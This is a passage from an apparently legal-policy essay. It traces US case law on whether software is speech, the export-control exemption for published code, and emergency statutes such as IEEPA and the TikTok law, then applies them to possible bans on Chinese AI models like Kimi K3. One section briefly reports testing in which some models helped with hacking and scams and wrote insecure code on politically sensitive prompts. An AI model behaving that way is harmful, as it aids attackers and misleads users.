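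On 30 September 1999, after a majority of the Ninth Circuit's active judges had voted to rehear *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) before a larger panel, Chief Judge Procter Hug ordered the three-judge opinion withdrawn. The larger panel never ruled. Accounts differ on how the case ended. Rozenshtein has written that the State Department settled, while a later appeals court opinion reports that the Ninth Circuit withdrew the rehearing as moot. The second account is probably safer, because the government had by then rewritten its rules.

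### Junger and the musical score

Peter Junger, who taught computer law at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. He also worried that the deemed-export rule might stop him from admitting foreign students to his class, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*.

Much as in Karn's case, the Commerce Department told Junger that he could export the first chapter of his textbook on paper but would need a licence for the electronic version if it contained the controlled code. He sued instead of applying for one.

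In July 1998 Judge James Gwin ruled against him. Gwin thought people exported encryption code "to transfer functions, not to communicate ideas", and that the software was no different from encryption hardware. According to a summary by Martin Samson, who keeps an online library of internet cases, Gwin found the rules content-neutral and sufficiently tailored, partly because academics could still say what they liked in print. Richey had reasoned the same way, except that he had been willing to assume the code was speech.

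The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Junger v. Daley* on 4 April 2000. Three judges unanimously held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. They compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. What the code does when it runs would matter later, when a court decided whether the government had justified its rule.

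The judges chose intermediate scrutiny for that later stage and sent the case back so that the trial court could apply it to the regulations, which had changed three months earlier.

The musical-score argument has a serious weakness, which the law professor Orin Kerr pointed out at the time and Rozenshtein (2024) raised again in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. Every object is an excellent means of exchanging ideas about itself. The best way to explain a new padlock, for example, is to hand it to somebody and let them take it apart. If that made an object speech, the government could regulate almost nothing without meeting First Amendment scrutiny.

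Junger's defenders could answer that source code, unlike a padlock, is written in a language for other people to read. That is a fair answer for a professor's teaching examples, but it gets weaker as programs get longer and have fewer readers.

### The rule change of January 2000

On 14 January 2000 the Commerce Department stopped requiring a licence for publicly available encryption source code. Anyone could post it online without prior review, as long as they sent the department the web address or a copy. Knowingly exporting the code to a few embargoed countries remained illegal, but posting it on an open website did not count as knowing export merely because someone in one of those countries could download it.

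American software companies had complained for years that the controls helped foreign competitors, so the litigation was only one of several reasons for the change. The change let Bernstein and Junger do nearly everything they had sued to do, and a court will not normally decide a constitutional question about a rule the government has abandoned. When Bernstein challenged the new rules as well, a judge dismissed the suit in 2003 and invited him to return if the government made a concrete threat of enforcement.

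The government also avoided the risk of losing in the Supreme Court. By giving up a restriction that was already failing, it preserved, intentionally or not, the argument that it could impose a similar one on another kind of software.

### Corley and the DVD code

The next important case arose under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which made it illegal to offer the public tools for breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. Film studios locked their DVDs with an encryption system called CSS. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted the source code and object code of DeCSS, a program that unlocked them. The studios sued and won an order against him.

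The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit upheld the order in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). The judges considered whom a programmer is communicating with, rather than whether code in general is speech, and reached a different answer for each audience, as Judge Cheryl Krause explains in her opinion in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026).

A programmer who sends commands to a computer is not speaking in the constitutional sense. A programmer who addresses an ordinary user may be speaking if the program gives the user information to think about, but not if the user only has to click something and the program does the rest. The court treated both source code and object code as speech when programmers use them to communicate with each other, because a skilled reader can get information out of either.

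Corley's code passed that test, but he still lost. The judges applied intermediate scrutiny, as the Sixth Circuit had in Junger's case, and, unlike that court, completed the analysis. The law applied to DeCSS because the program could instruct a computer to decrypt a DVD, a capability the judges held was not speech. The ban also covered the text, even for someone who only wanted to read it, because the text and the capability were in the same file.

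*Corley* is a more useful precedent for governments than *Bernstein* is for publishers, and unlike *Bernstein*, it is still law. It allows a court to accept that publishing code is speech and still uphold a ban. Its reach is limited, though, because Congress had passed a statute aimed at a defined kind of tool, and the court enforced it against a publisher who had already posted the program. Corley did not need an official's permission to publish, so the case did not raise the licensing problem that led the *Bernstein* court to strike down the encryption rules.

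### Printable guns

Defense Distributed is a Texas company that publishes computer files for making guns. Its best-known design is the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that a 3D printer can produce without a serial number. After the company put its files online in 2012 and 2013, the State Department told it to take them down under the same munitions export rules it had applied to Karn and Bernstein.

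The company sued, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals refused, by two votes to one, to block the department while the case continued. Without deciding whether the files were speech, the majority reasoned that wrongly blocking the department would put the files online permanently, while wrongly refusing to do so would silence the company only temporarily. Judge Warren had compared his two possible mistakes in much the same way in the hydrogen-bomb case. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as CertPool's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al* records, and the department settled in 2018.

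In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue the company if it kept publishing the files for residents of the state. The company took them off its website and for a few months mailed them to customers on USB drives. In November the legislature made it a crime to distribute, to anyone in the state without a gunmaker's licence, digital instructions that can program a 3D printer to make a firearm or its parts.

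The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, some of whose members wanted the files, challenged both the letter and the law. The parties spent much of the next seven years disputing whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey. The Fifth Circuit held that a Texas judge had wrongly transferred the case to New Jersey and asked for it back, but the New Jersey court refused.

The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit finally reached the speech claim on 12 February 2026, and all three judges ruled for New Jersey. Krause, who wrote the opinion, separated two questions that older cases had sometimes run together. The first is whether the First Amendment applies at all, which lawyers call coverage, and the second is whether the person claiming its protection wins. The Sixth Circuit had held that all source code is covered and considered the code's function only at the second question,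 but Krause considered function when deciding coverage. She reasoned that because code is always functional, a court cannot assume that the First Amendment covers it. The person relying on the First Amendment must show that the use of the code that the law burdens communicates ideas, and purely functional code is not covered.

She rejected the comparison with musicians because a score can only produce music, which is always expressive. She preferred Kerr's examples. Robbing a bank is an instructive way to teach bank robbery, but nobody has a constitutional right to do it. Laws against distributing ransomware do not violate the First Amendment merely because ransomware is code. She also cited cases in which courts treated aeronautical charts as products, more like a compass than a book, even though the charts contain plenty of information.

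Krause's test depends on the facts of each case. A court looks at:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code
- how people actually use it
- who is communicating with whom through it
- what the code is for
- what it communicates, if anything.

Defense Distributed's case failed before any court could weigh these considerations. The company's complaint listed file types without explaining what each file contained, how anyone used it or which files the New Jersey law prohibited. Some clearly fell outside the law, including a plain text file about the National Firearms Act. The complaint asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, but Krause gave that assertion no weight because no facts supported it. The company had declined the trial judge's offer to let it add the missing facts, and the Third Circuit affirmed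 the dismissal.

Some descriptions overstate the ruling, including Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026), which comes from a gun-control organisation whose sister group had filed a brief supporting New Jersey. Krause decided only that this complaint did not contain enough to tell whether design files for guns are speech, whether the law is content-based or whether it is a prior restraint. A publisher who filed a more detailed complaint could still win in the same court.

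Knapp (2026) reported in *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* that the full Third Circuit refused on 10 April to rehear the case. In August the company asked the Supreme Court to hear it. Its lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), argue in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that the Third Circuit considered function at the wrong stage. Courts treat threats and incitement as speech despite the harm they do, and then ask when the government may punish them. Under Krause's approach, a publisher might need something close to an expert report to start a lawsuit, and publishers of unfamiliar technology would have the most trouble.

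Two weeks after the ruling, a federal trial judge in Florida who was not bound by it adopted Krause's test in *CTRLPew v. Chiu*. The judge denied a publisher temporary relief because the complaint did not contain enough facts to apply the test. Under the Sixth Circuit's rule, the government would at least have had to justify the restriction.

The petition is less persuasive when it presents the case as ideal for settling the question, because a justice who wanted to avoid the issue could easily find a reason. Defense Distributed turned down an opportunity to describe its own files. Junger's case was also about source code that a teacher wrote for students to read, while the gun files are mostly digital models of objects, so the two appeals courts were not considering quite the same thing.

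New Jersey initially chose not to respond to the petition. The U.S. Supreme Court requested a response on 24 September, which suggests that at least one justice was interested, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November. The Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) showed no decision at the start of December.

### What the courts held, and where it is law

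No appellate ruling now in force goes as far as "code is speech", the slogan to which campaigners against software controls often reduce these cases. An appeals court's published decision binds federal judges only in the states of its circuit, and a trial judge's decision binds none.

| Ruling | What the court decided about code | Where it binds federal judges |
|---|---|---|
| *Karn* (trial court, 1996) | Assumed the disk's contents were speech and upheld the licence requirement | Nowhere |
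| *Bernstein* (Ninth Circuit, 1999) | Source code, as cryptographers use it, is expression; the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint | Nowhere, since the court withdrew the opinion |
| *Junger* (Sixth Circuit, 2000) | The First Amendment protects source code; intermediate scrutiny applies | Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio, Tennessee |
| *Corley* (Second Circuit, 2001) | Code that informs a human reader is speech, but a ban based on its function is valid | Connecticut, New York, Vermont |
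| *Defense Distributed* (Third Circuit, 2026) | The First Amendment covers code only where the publisher shows an expressive use | Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania, the US Virgin Islands |

The most famous of these rulings therefore has no legal force, even in California, where Bernstein brought his suit and many of the largest AI companies have their headquarters. Judges still cite its reasoning.

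In *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022), the appeals court in Washington, D.C., remarked that writing and sharing code is protected speech and that every appeals court to consider the question agreed. The government had conceded the point, so the remark carries less weight than a contested ruling. The claim of unanimity is also out of date, because the Third Circuit no longer agrees.

The largest gap in these cases concerns object code. Fletcher expressed no opinion on whether it is speech, because Snuffle involved no object code and nobody had submitted evidence about it, though Mark and Scher write that the Ninth Circuit rejected the idea. Patel, the trial judge, had thought that object code was a language like any other. *Corley* protected it when programmers use it to communicate with each other, and Krause made protection depend on the facts of each case. These cases therefore give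 no clear rule to a developer who wants to publish a file that no human can read, as is largely true of model weights.

The courts also never decided whether a well-designed licensing scheme for software would be constitutional. The court in *Bernstein* found the encryption scheme's procedures inadequate, and the Commerce Department dropped the scheme without trying to repair it. No court tested a claim that publishing a particular program would cause a catastrophe. The Fifth Circuit came closest, but it ruled only on whether to keep a restriction in place during a lawsuit.

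Suppose a state made it a crime to publish a particular kind of AI software, and one developer challenged it in Ohio and another in New Jersey. If the software was source code, the Ohio developer could cite *Junger*, and the state would have to satisfy intermediate scrutiny. The New Jersey developer would first have to explain who reads the code and what they learn from it. If that explanation succeeded, the two cases would be much the same, and *Corley* suggests that the state would have a good chance of winning either.

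### The publication exclusion

The dispute's lasting result is a set of exemptions in the export rules. Under section 734.7 of the EAR, the Commerce Department does not control published unclassified technology or software, meaning that it has been "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The section's examples include subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries, conferences that the interested public can attend, and posting on a public website.

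Export regulations excluded published information long before the encryption suits, and Bernstein complained partly that the Commerce Department had removed this exclusion for encryption software. The January 2000 rule allowed the export of encryption source code, at first under a licence exception that kept the code formally under the department's control. Later amendments removed published encryption source code from the regulations entirely if the publisher notified the government. A 2016 revision explicitly added internet posting to the definition of published information, and in 2021 the department dropped the notice requirement for code that uses standard cryptography.

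The exclusion protects publishers more than most of the judgments in the table do. It applies in every state, whether or not the software is speech, and publishers can use it without suing. A developer who puts a model's weights on a public website for anyone to copy can argue that the weights are no longer subject to export controls at all. The exclusion protects a company that provides hosted access much less, because the company publishes only the model's answers.

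The exemption for published software is a regulation, so the Commerce Department can amend it. The department did so in 2020, when the government moved most civilian firearms from the State Department's export control list to Commerce's. It added a paragraph to section 734.7 that keeps certain files under export control even after someone has posted them on the internet. The paragraph covers files that are ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool to produce a firearm, or its frame or receiver. The department could add a similar paragraph for AI models, and a developer who objected would then need a court to decide the questions that the encryption cases left open.

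## Emergency powers, foreign apps and Chinese AI models, 1950 to 2026

Export rules mainly cover what leaves the country or reaches foreigners. A president who wanted to block Americans' access to an AI model, whether American or foreign, would need other authority, most likely a statute written for wars and emergencies.

### The steel mills

In April 1952, with American troops in Korea and the steelworkers about to strike, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Truman did not rely on any statute. Congress had given him a slow procedure for requisitioning property and a way to ask a court to delay the strike, but he used neither. The owners sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) the Supreme Court held 6–3 that he had no power to seize the mills.

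Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court, but judges now mostly rely on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorts presidential acts by what Congress has done. A president has the most power when he acts with Congress's authorisation, because he has his own powers plus whatever Congress can delegate. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, he acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the result depends on the circumstances. He has the least power when he acts against Congress's will, and a court can then uphold the act only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control. Jackson placed the steel seizure in this last category because Congress had passed three statutes on seizing property and none of them covered it.

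An order to switch off an American company's hosted model for American users (test case B) would probably fail for the same reason if the president cited only the powers of his office. Government lawyers would therefore look for a statute, and several old ones are available.

### Defence contracts and telephone lines

The Defense Production Act of 1950 applies to American companies even if they have no foreign connection, and the president can use it without declaring an emergency. He may require a company to accept defence contracts and fill them before its other orders, and may allocate materials, services and facilities as he thinks the national defence requires. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, however, he must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that he cannot otherwise meet defence needs without causing real hardship in that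 market.

Presidents have mostly used the Defense Production Act to make companies supply more, which makes it an awkward way to restrict anything. The Pentagon threatened to use it on Anthropic in early 2026 to get fewer limits on its own use of the company's models. But the Act's power to allocate goods can also restrict access to them. In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used that power to hold back exports of scarce masks and gloves. Access to a model is scarce only because the computers that run it are. A president could perhaps order a provider to reserve its computers for the military, and civilians would lose service, but that reasoning would not support an order to withdraw a model because it is dangerous.

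President Joe Biden used a different part of the Act, which lets the president collect information from industry. His executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including who held the weights and the results of its safety tests. Critics objected that Congress had meant this section for surveys of industrial capacity. The order did not stop anyone from releasing a model. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule to make the reports routine.

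Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the president more drastic powers over communications. After proclaiming a national emergency, he may close radio stations or put them under government control. He may do the same to facilities for wire communication only after proclaiming a state or threat of war involving the United States, and that power ends within six months after the war or threat does. The government must pay the owners fair compensation in both cases. Congress added the power over wires in January 1942, with telephone and telegraph companies in mind.

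No president has used section 706 against the internet. A government lawyer could argue that a data centre answering users' requests is a facility for wire communication, since the Act's definition includes equipment and services incidental to transmission. But AI providers use the network much as banks and newspapers do, so that reading would let the president close any of them in wartime. The section also would not cover a model running on a private computer.

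### IEEPA and the tariff ruling

In practice, presidents use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). They declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 and must renew it each year. Congress can end an emergency by resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, so Congress effectively needs two-thirds of both houses. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts noted that dozens of IEEPA emergencies were still running, including the first, declared during the Iranian hostage crisis.

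To use IEEPA, the president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. He may then regulate, block or prohibit almost any dealing in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. These orders bind Americans, who can face up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. Because IEEPA requires a foreign interest, it gives the president no obvious power over an American using an American company's model. It could cover that company's foreign customers, as well as Americans who deal with a Chinese developer.

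In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs under IEEPA, including at least 10 per cent on goods from every trading partner. He relied on the president's power to "regulate" importation. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that this power does not authorise tariffs. Tariffs are taxes, the government could not name another statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax, and no earlier president had claimed that power under IEEPA.

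The ruling is of limited help to an AI company challenging a ban on a Chinese model. Roberts listed blocking imports and prohibiting transactions among the actions IEEPA allows, and such a ban would do exactly that. He also declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports. The ruling would matter more if a president tried to use IEEPA for something other than a ban, such as charging developers a fee or requiring them to pass safety tests before release.

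The six justices in the majority disagreed about method. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied partly on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress, and refused to make an exception for emergency statutes. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the ordinary meaning of the words was enough. The three dissenters thought the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. So if a president banned Chinese models under IEEPA, a challenger might not find five justices willing to apply the doctrine. An order against a domestic model would be more vulnerable, because the dissenters' foreign affairs exception would be much harder to invoke. That would make section 706 and the Defense Production Act risky choices for a president claiming a new power under these old statutes.

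The tariff case also shows that an unlawful order can stay in force long after a court first rules against it. The lower courts that ruled against the tariffs in 2025 paused their own decisions (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so importers kept paying until the Supreme Court ruled. A company forced to keep a model offline for that long might have replaced the model before winning its case.

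### Information and informational materials

The Berman Amendment limits the president's powers under IEEPA. Congressman Howard Berman proposed it in 1988, after customs officers had been seizing publications from embargoed countries such as Cuba. Under the amendment, the president may not "regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly" the import or export of "any information or informational materials", whether or not the exchange is commercial. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs, compact disks, CD-ROMs, artworks and news wire feeds. After the Treasury Department read the exception narrowly, Congress broadened it in 1994 and added the words "regardless of format or medium of transmission". The exception does not cover exports that certain other laws control, or acts that the espionage laws prohibit.

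Courts decided the lawsuits over Trump's August 2020 order against TikTok's owner, ByteDance, on the basis of this exception. A second order under IEEPA prohibited dealings with the Chinese company Tencent that involved its messaging app WeChat. The Commerce Department then specified that app stores would have to stop offering TikTok in September, and that in November companies would have to stop providing the hosting and network services it needed.

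On 27 September, hours before the app-store ban was due to begin, Judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked it. The government argued that it was regulating only business dealings, not videos. Nichols replied that Congress had barred indirect regulation of such material too, and that the ban's purpose and effect were to stop Americans from exchanging films, photographs and news with people abroad. He also rejected as implausible the government's argument that ordinary TikTok videos fell within the espionage exception. In December he blocked the remaining prohibitions on similar grounds.

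Three people who earned money from their TikTok videos brought a separate case in Pennsylvania. Judge Wendy Beetlestone ruled for them on 30 October, also under the Berman Amendment. She noted that the government had described the threat from the app only in hypothetical terms.

A group of users sued in San Francisco, and Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler blocked the WeChat prohibitions on 19 September because they raised serious First Amendment questions. Many Chinese speakers in the United States had no practical substitute for the app, and the government had plenty of evidence about China in general but little evidence that a complete ban was needed. Beeler suggested milder measures, such as keeping the app off government devices. Tencent, which owns WeChat, was not a party, so the case is a useful precedent for people who lose access to a foreign AI service and want to sue without its provider.

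President Biden withdrew both orders in June 2021, before any appeals court had ruled, so these are trial-court decisions that bind no other judge.

### The 2024 TikTok law

The Berman Amendment limits only what a president may do under IEEPA, so Congress avoided it by passing a separate statute in April 2024. The law made it illegal for app stores and hosting companies to distribute, maintain or update TikTok from 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance sold it. A company that broke the law could owe $5,000 for each American user it had helped to reach the app, but users faced no penalty.

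In January 2025, two days before the law took effect, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it under intermediate scrutiny. The justices accepted Congress's concern about data. According to the record, TikTok could collect users' ages, phone numbers, precise locations, private messages, viewing histories and phone contacts, including people who had never used the app. Chinese law could require ByteDance to share this data with the Chinese government, which might use it to track federal employees, gather material for blackmail or spy on companies. The Court considered the sale requirement well matched to the problem because a new owner would end China's control and keep the app running.

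Congress also feared that China would secretly adjust TikTok's recommendations to influence Americans, a reason much closer to regulating content. The Court did not decide whether this reason would have been enough to justify the law, because it was satisfied that Congress would have passed the law over data concerns alone. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, wrote that he seriously doubted the law was content-neutral. The Court also warned that a law aimed at any other speaker would need its own analysis.

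The law lets a president act against other apps controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, but it is poorly suited to AI. To be covered, an app must have more than a million monthly users and let them post material for one another. Chatbot users mostly write to the model, and an open-weight model is not an app.

TikTok shut down in the United States for less than a day. Although the Supreme Court had upheld the law, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it and repeated the instruction through 2025, until a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese investors took over the American business in January 2026.

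### Executive Order 13873 and Kaspersky

The government can also restrict some foreign technology under existing law. In May 2019 Trump issued Executive Order 13873, which declared an IEEPA emergency over foreign adversaries' ability to exploit American information and communications systems. The order lets the Commerce Department prohibit transactions in technology or services from companies that a foreign adversary owns, controls or has legal power over, if the department finds an undue or unacceptable risk. The department's list of adversaries includes China and Russia. "Transaction" covers importing, installing and using the technology, so on paper the power extends to test case C, a ban on residents downloading or running a model.

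The order is meant for technology coming into the country. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that this would have made it a poor basis for the June 2026 order, which concerned foreigners' access to American models. The earlier order suits a Chinese model used in the United States much better.

The Commerce Department first used this power to ban a company's products in June 2024, against the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. It concluded that the risk was unacceptable however well the software worked, because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services and antivirus software has privileged access to the machines it protects. Kaspersky could not sign new American customers after 20 July or send updates to existing ones after 29 September. People who kept using the software faced no penalty, but antivirus software soon becomes ineffective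 without updates. Kaspersky closed its American business.

In January 2025 the department used the power more broadly, to restrict technology from Chinese and Russian suppliers in internet-connected cars. That rule covered a type of product instead of naming one company. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an article on policy for Chinese models, treats the Kaspersky and car rules as the two available templates. Officials could name a developer such as Moonshot AI, or use test results to define which models, developers and uses a rule would cover. Either kind of rule could stop American companies from hosting a Chinese model or sending requests to servers in China.

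The Berman Amendment also limits Executive Order 13873, because the order rests on IEEPA. Courts blocked the 2020 TikTok order even though it relied on the same declared emergency. No court has decided whether the amendment's exception covers software like Kaspersky's, a service that ran inside the customer's computer and conveyed little information.

A file of weights is a harder case. An importer would point out that the file already exists in finished form, that the developer published it for anyone to copy, and that Congress listed CD-ROMs and told presidents to ignore the format. The government would answer that people read, watch or listen to everything on the list, and that nobody reads, watches or listens to weights. The importer's argument seems somewhat stronger for weights than for a hosted model, which generates its answers only on request. One of the suits against the June 2026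 order nevertheless includes a Berman argument for a hosted model.

### Kimi K3 and the measures against Chinese models

The Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model up to then, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026). Sceptics rated it about equal to the best public models from earlier in the year.

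On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distillation, meaning that it trained K3 on the answers of Anthropic's model Fable. He also alleged that Moonshot had used export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded that sanctions were possible, as were additions to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which Americans may not export controlled goods without a licence.

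Officials had been discussing restrictions for some time. In 2025 they considered four measures, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026):

- adding several Chinese AI companies to the Entity List
- an official warning against using their models
- an executive order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
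- Commerce Department rules against Chinese open-weight models, based on its powers over supply chains.

Colleagues who opposed new regulation stopped all four. In June 2026 the administration also held off on adding the AI developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved the additions, but the government wanted to avoid friction with Beijing. Support for a ban grew again after K3 appeared.

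Adding a developer to the Entity List is the threat officials make most often, but it would do the least to stop Americans from using these models. As Stout (2026) explains in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, the list restricts exports to the listed company and does not stop an American from downloading what that company has published, although Axios described a listing as effectively cutting off American access. For example, Zhipu, another Chinese developer, is already on the list, and the American coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have offered its models.

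Treasury sanctions would do more, because they can prohibit nearly all dealings with a company. According to Just Security, K3's licence requires a company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. A large American cloud provider could not sign that agreement if Moonshot were sanctioned. A student or small business that downloads the file for free does not need a separate agreement.

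The case for restriction starts with how the models behave. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre has found that Chinese models are easier to hijack than American ones. One DeepSeek model complied with every request the testers made for help with hacking and scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. The security company CrowdStrike found that an earlier DeepSeek model was up to 50 per cent more likely to write severely insecure code when a prompt mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. The models also repeat the party's account of subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, even when they run on American computers.

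Members of Congress worry about dependence as well. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report on 20 November after a seven-month investigation. They compare Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which rural carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later spent $5 billion removing. They also warn that the models' hacking skills are improving quickly. In July, British and American government testers found K3 well behind the leading models at cyberattacks. The committees say that by September an American developer was reporting that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

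Stout's main objection is that a ban would not address the conduct officials complain about. Kratsios alleged fraudulent access to Anthropic's service and smuggled chips, and neither involves publishing weights. Anthropic can spot suspicious accounts long before any regulator can. A ban would also protect a few American companies from cheap competitors and take away models that defenders can run on their own computers. The White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the leading closed labs wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Stout seems right about the alleged theft, but that does not address the concern about a model that writes exploits for anyone who downloads it.

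A government defending a ban would have to choose its reasons carefully. The Supreme Court's reasoning about TikTok applies to Moonshot's own hosted service, because users' prompts go to a Chinese company, but it hardly applies to the same model running on an American server. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, says it runs Chinese models only through approved American providers. A government could object to party propaganda in both cases, but that objection concerns the content of the model's output, and the Court avoided relying on a content-based reason in the TikTok case. A ban based on a model's vulnerability to hijacking or its ability to carry out cyberattacks would be safer, and it would be easier to defend if it also covered American models that failed the same tests.

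In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, proposes mandatory safety testing for every model, wherever it comes from. Just Security's article also warns that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to allies and businesses. Beeler's WeChat ruling suggests that a judge might also see such a ban as arbitrary.

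### What the government had adopted by December 2026

By early December 2026 the United States had not banned Americans from downloading, hosting or using Chinese models. The testing programme that the White House agreed with AI companies in August is voluntary and, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), explicitly does not restrict open models after release. In September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a non-binding joint advisory.

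The only major binding rule the Commerce Department issued that autumn, in force since 19 November, restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that sell significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule may slow Chinese developers, but it does not affect the models they have already published.

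The most concrete proposals in Congress concern what the government itself buys. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou 2026) describes two of them. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would do the same at the Defense Department for models from listed Chinese companies and models that others have derived from them. Neither was law when Zhou wrote in mid-October. These proposals face far less constitutional risk than a general ban because a government has much more freedom to choose its own suppliers than to choose its citizens' software. They might still push companies that sell to the government to drop Chinese models everywhere, since maintaining two versions of a product is expensive.

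In November, Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a rule that would make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) says officials hoped to discourage the practice without new restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. The government would be able to defend this rule more easily than a ban, because courts are more tolerant of rules that require businesses to state plain facts about their products. The rule would still need a statute to authorize it. The Defense Production Act, which Biden used to collect reports, is a poor choice because it requires the government to keep companies' information confidential on request, unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defence.

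The government would have to include itself on the list, because Reuters had reported in September that a federal website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. Commercial use is also considerable. In October the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese.

### Why a downloaded model is harder to reach than an app

An app like TikTok depends on companies the government can find, because Apple and Google distribute it, hosting companies carry its traffic, and it needs regular updates. Congress could therefore target those companies instead of users. Kaspersky's customers also needed regular updates from abroad. A copied model needs nothing further from its developer, and whoever holds the copy can rename it and build it into a product whose buyers never learn where it came from. The House committees made the same comparison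 with Huawei's equipment, which stays where it is installed.

MacCarthy disputes the usual conclusion that a ban would be pointless. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he argues that most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. He adds that governments ban many things that criminals can still obtain, and that a ban would at least keep ordinary businesses from using the models.

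He is probably right about K3. Even with each of its 2.8 trillion parameters stored in half a byte, the file takes up 1.4 terabytes, and few people own computers that can run it. But companies also publish small open-weight models that run on a laptop, and a ban on hosting would hardly affect them. It also would not stop a determined foreign attacker, who would download the file in a country where it is legal. A hosting ban would therefore work best against the businesses that worry officials least, except to the extent that officials worry about dependence.

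To restrict the downloaded copies themselves, officials would first have to show that IEEPA applies to them. The president's power under the act covers property in which a foreigner has an interest. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals held that the Treasury could not use IEEPA to sanction certain programs behind Tornado Cash, a service that conceals the source of cryptocurrency. Nobody could own, alter or control those programs once they were running, so they were not property in the required sense. A copied model file is similar because its developer can no longer withdraw it. The government could answer that Moonshot still sets licence terms for K3, and that a right to enforce them is an interest in the copy. That answer would be weaker for a model released with almost no conditions.

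A direct ban on users would also come closer to a precedent that the TikTok law avoided. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold foreign mail it classed as communist political propaganda until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court found that this burdened the addressee's right to receive the material. The post office had held an issue of the *Peking Review* addressed to the plaintiff, Corliss Lamont. A user who wanted K3 would argue that a complete ban is a heavier burden than returning a card. The government would argue that Lamont wanted something to read, whereas a model can break into computers. To choose between these arguments, a court would have to decide whether weights are speech.

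## Are model weights and outputs speech? The argument since 2023

Since 2023, American lawyers have been arguing about whether a file of weights is speech when a developer publishes it, as in test case A, and whether the text a model writes is speech when a user reads it. The second question matters most when a government switches off hosted access, as in case B. The answers can differ. For example, a video game is speech even though its machine code may not be. The Supreme Court treated video games as speech in 2011, when it struck down a California law that restricted sales of violent games to children.

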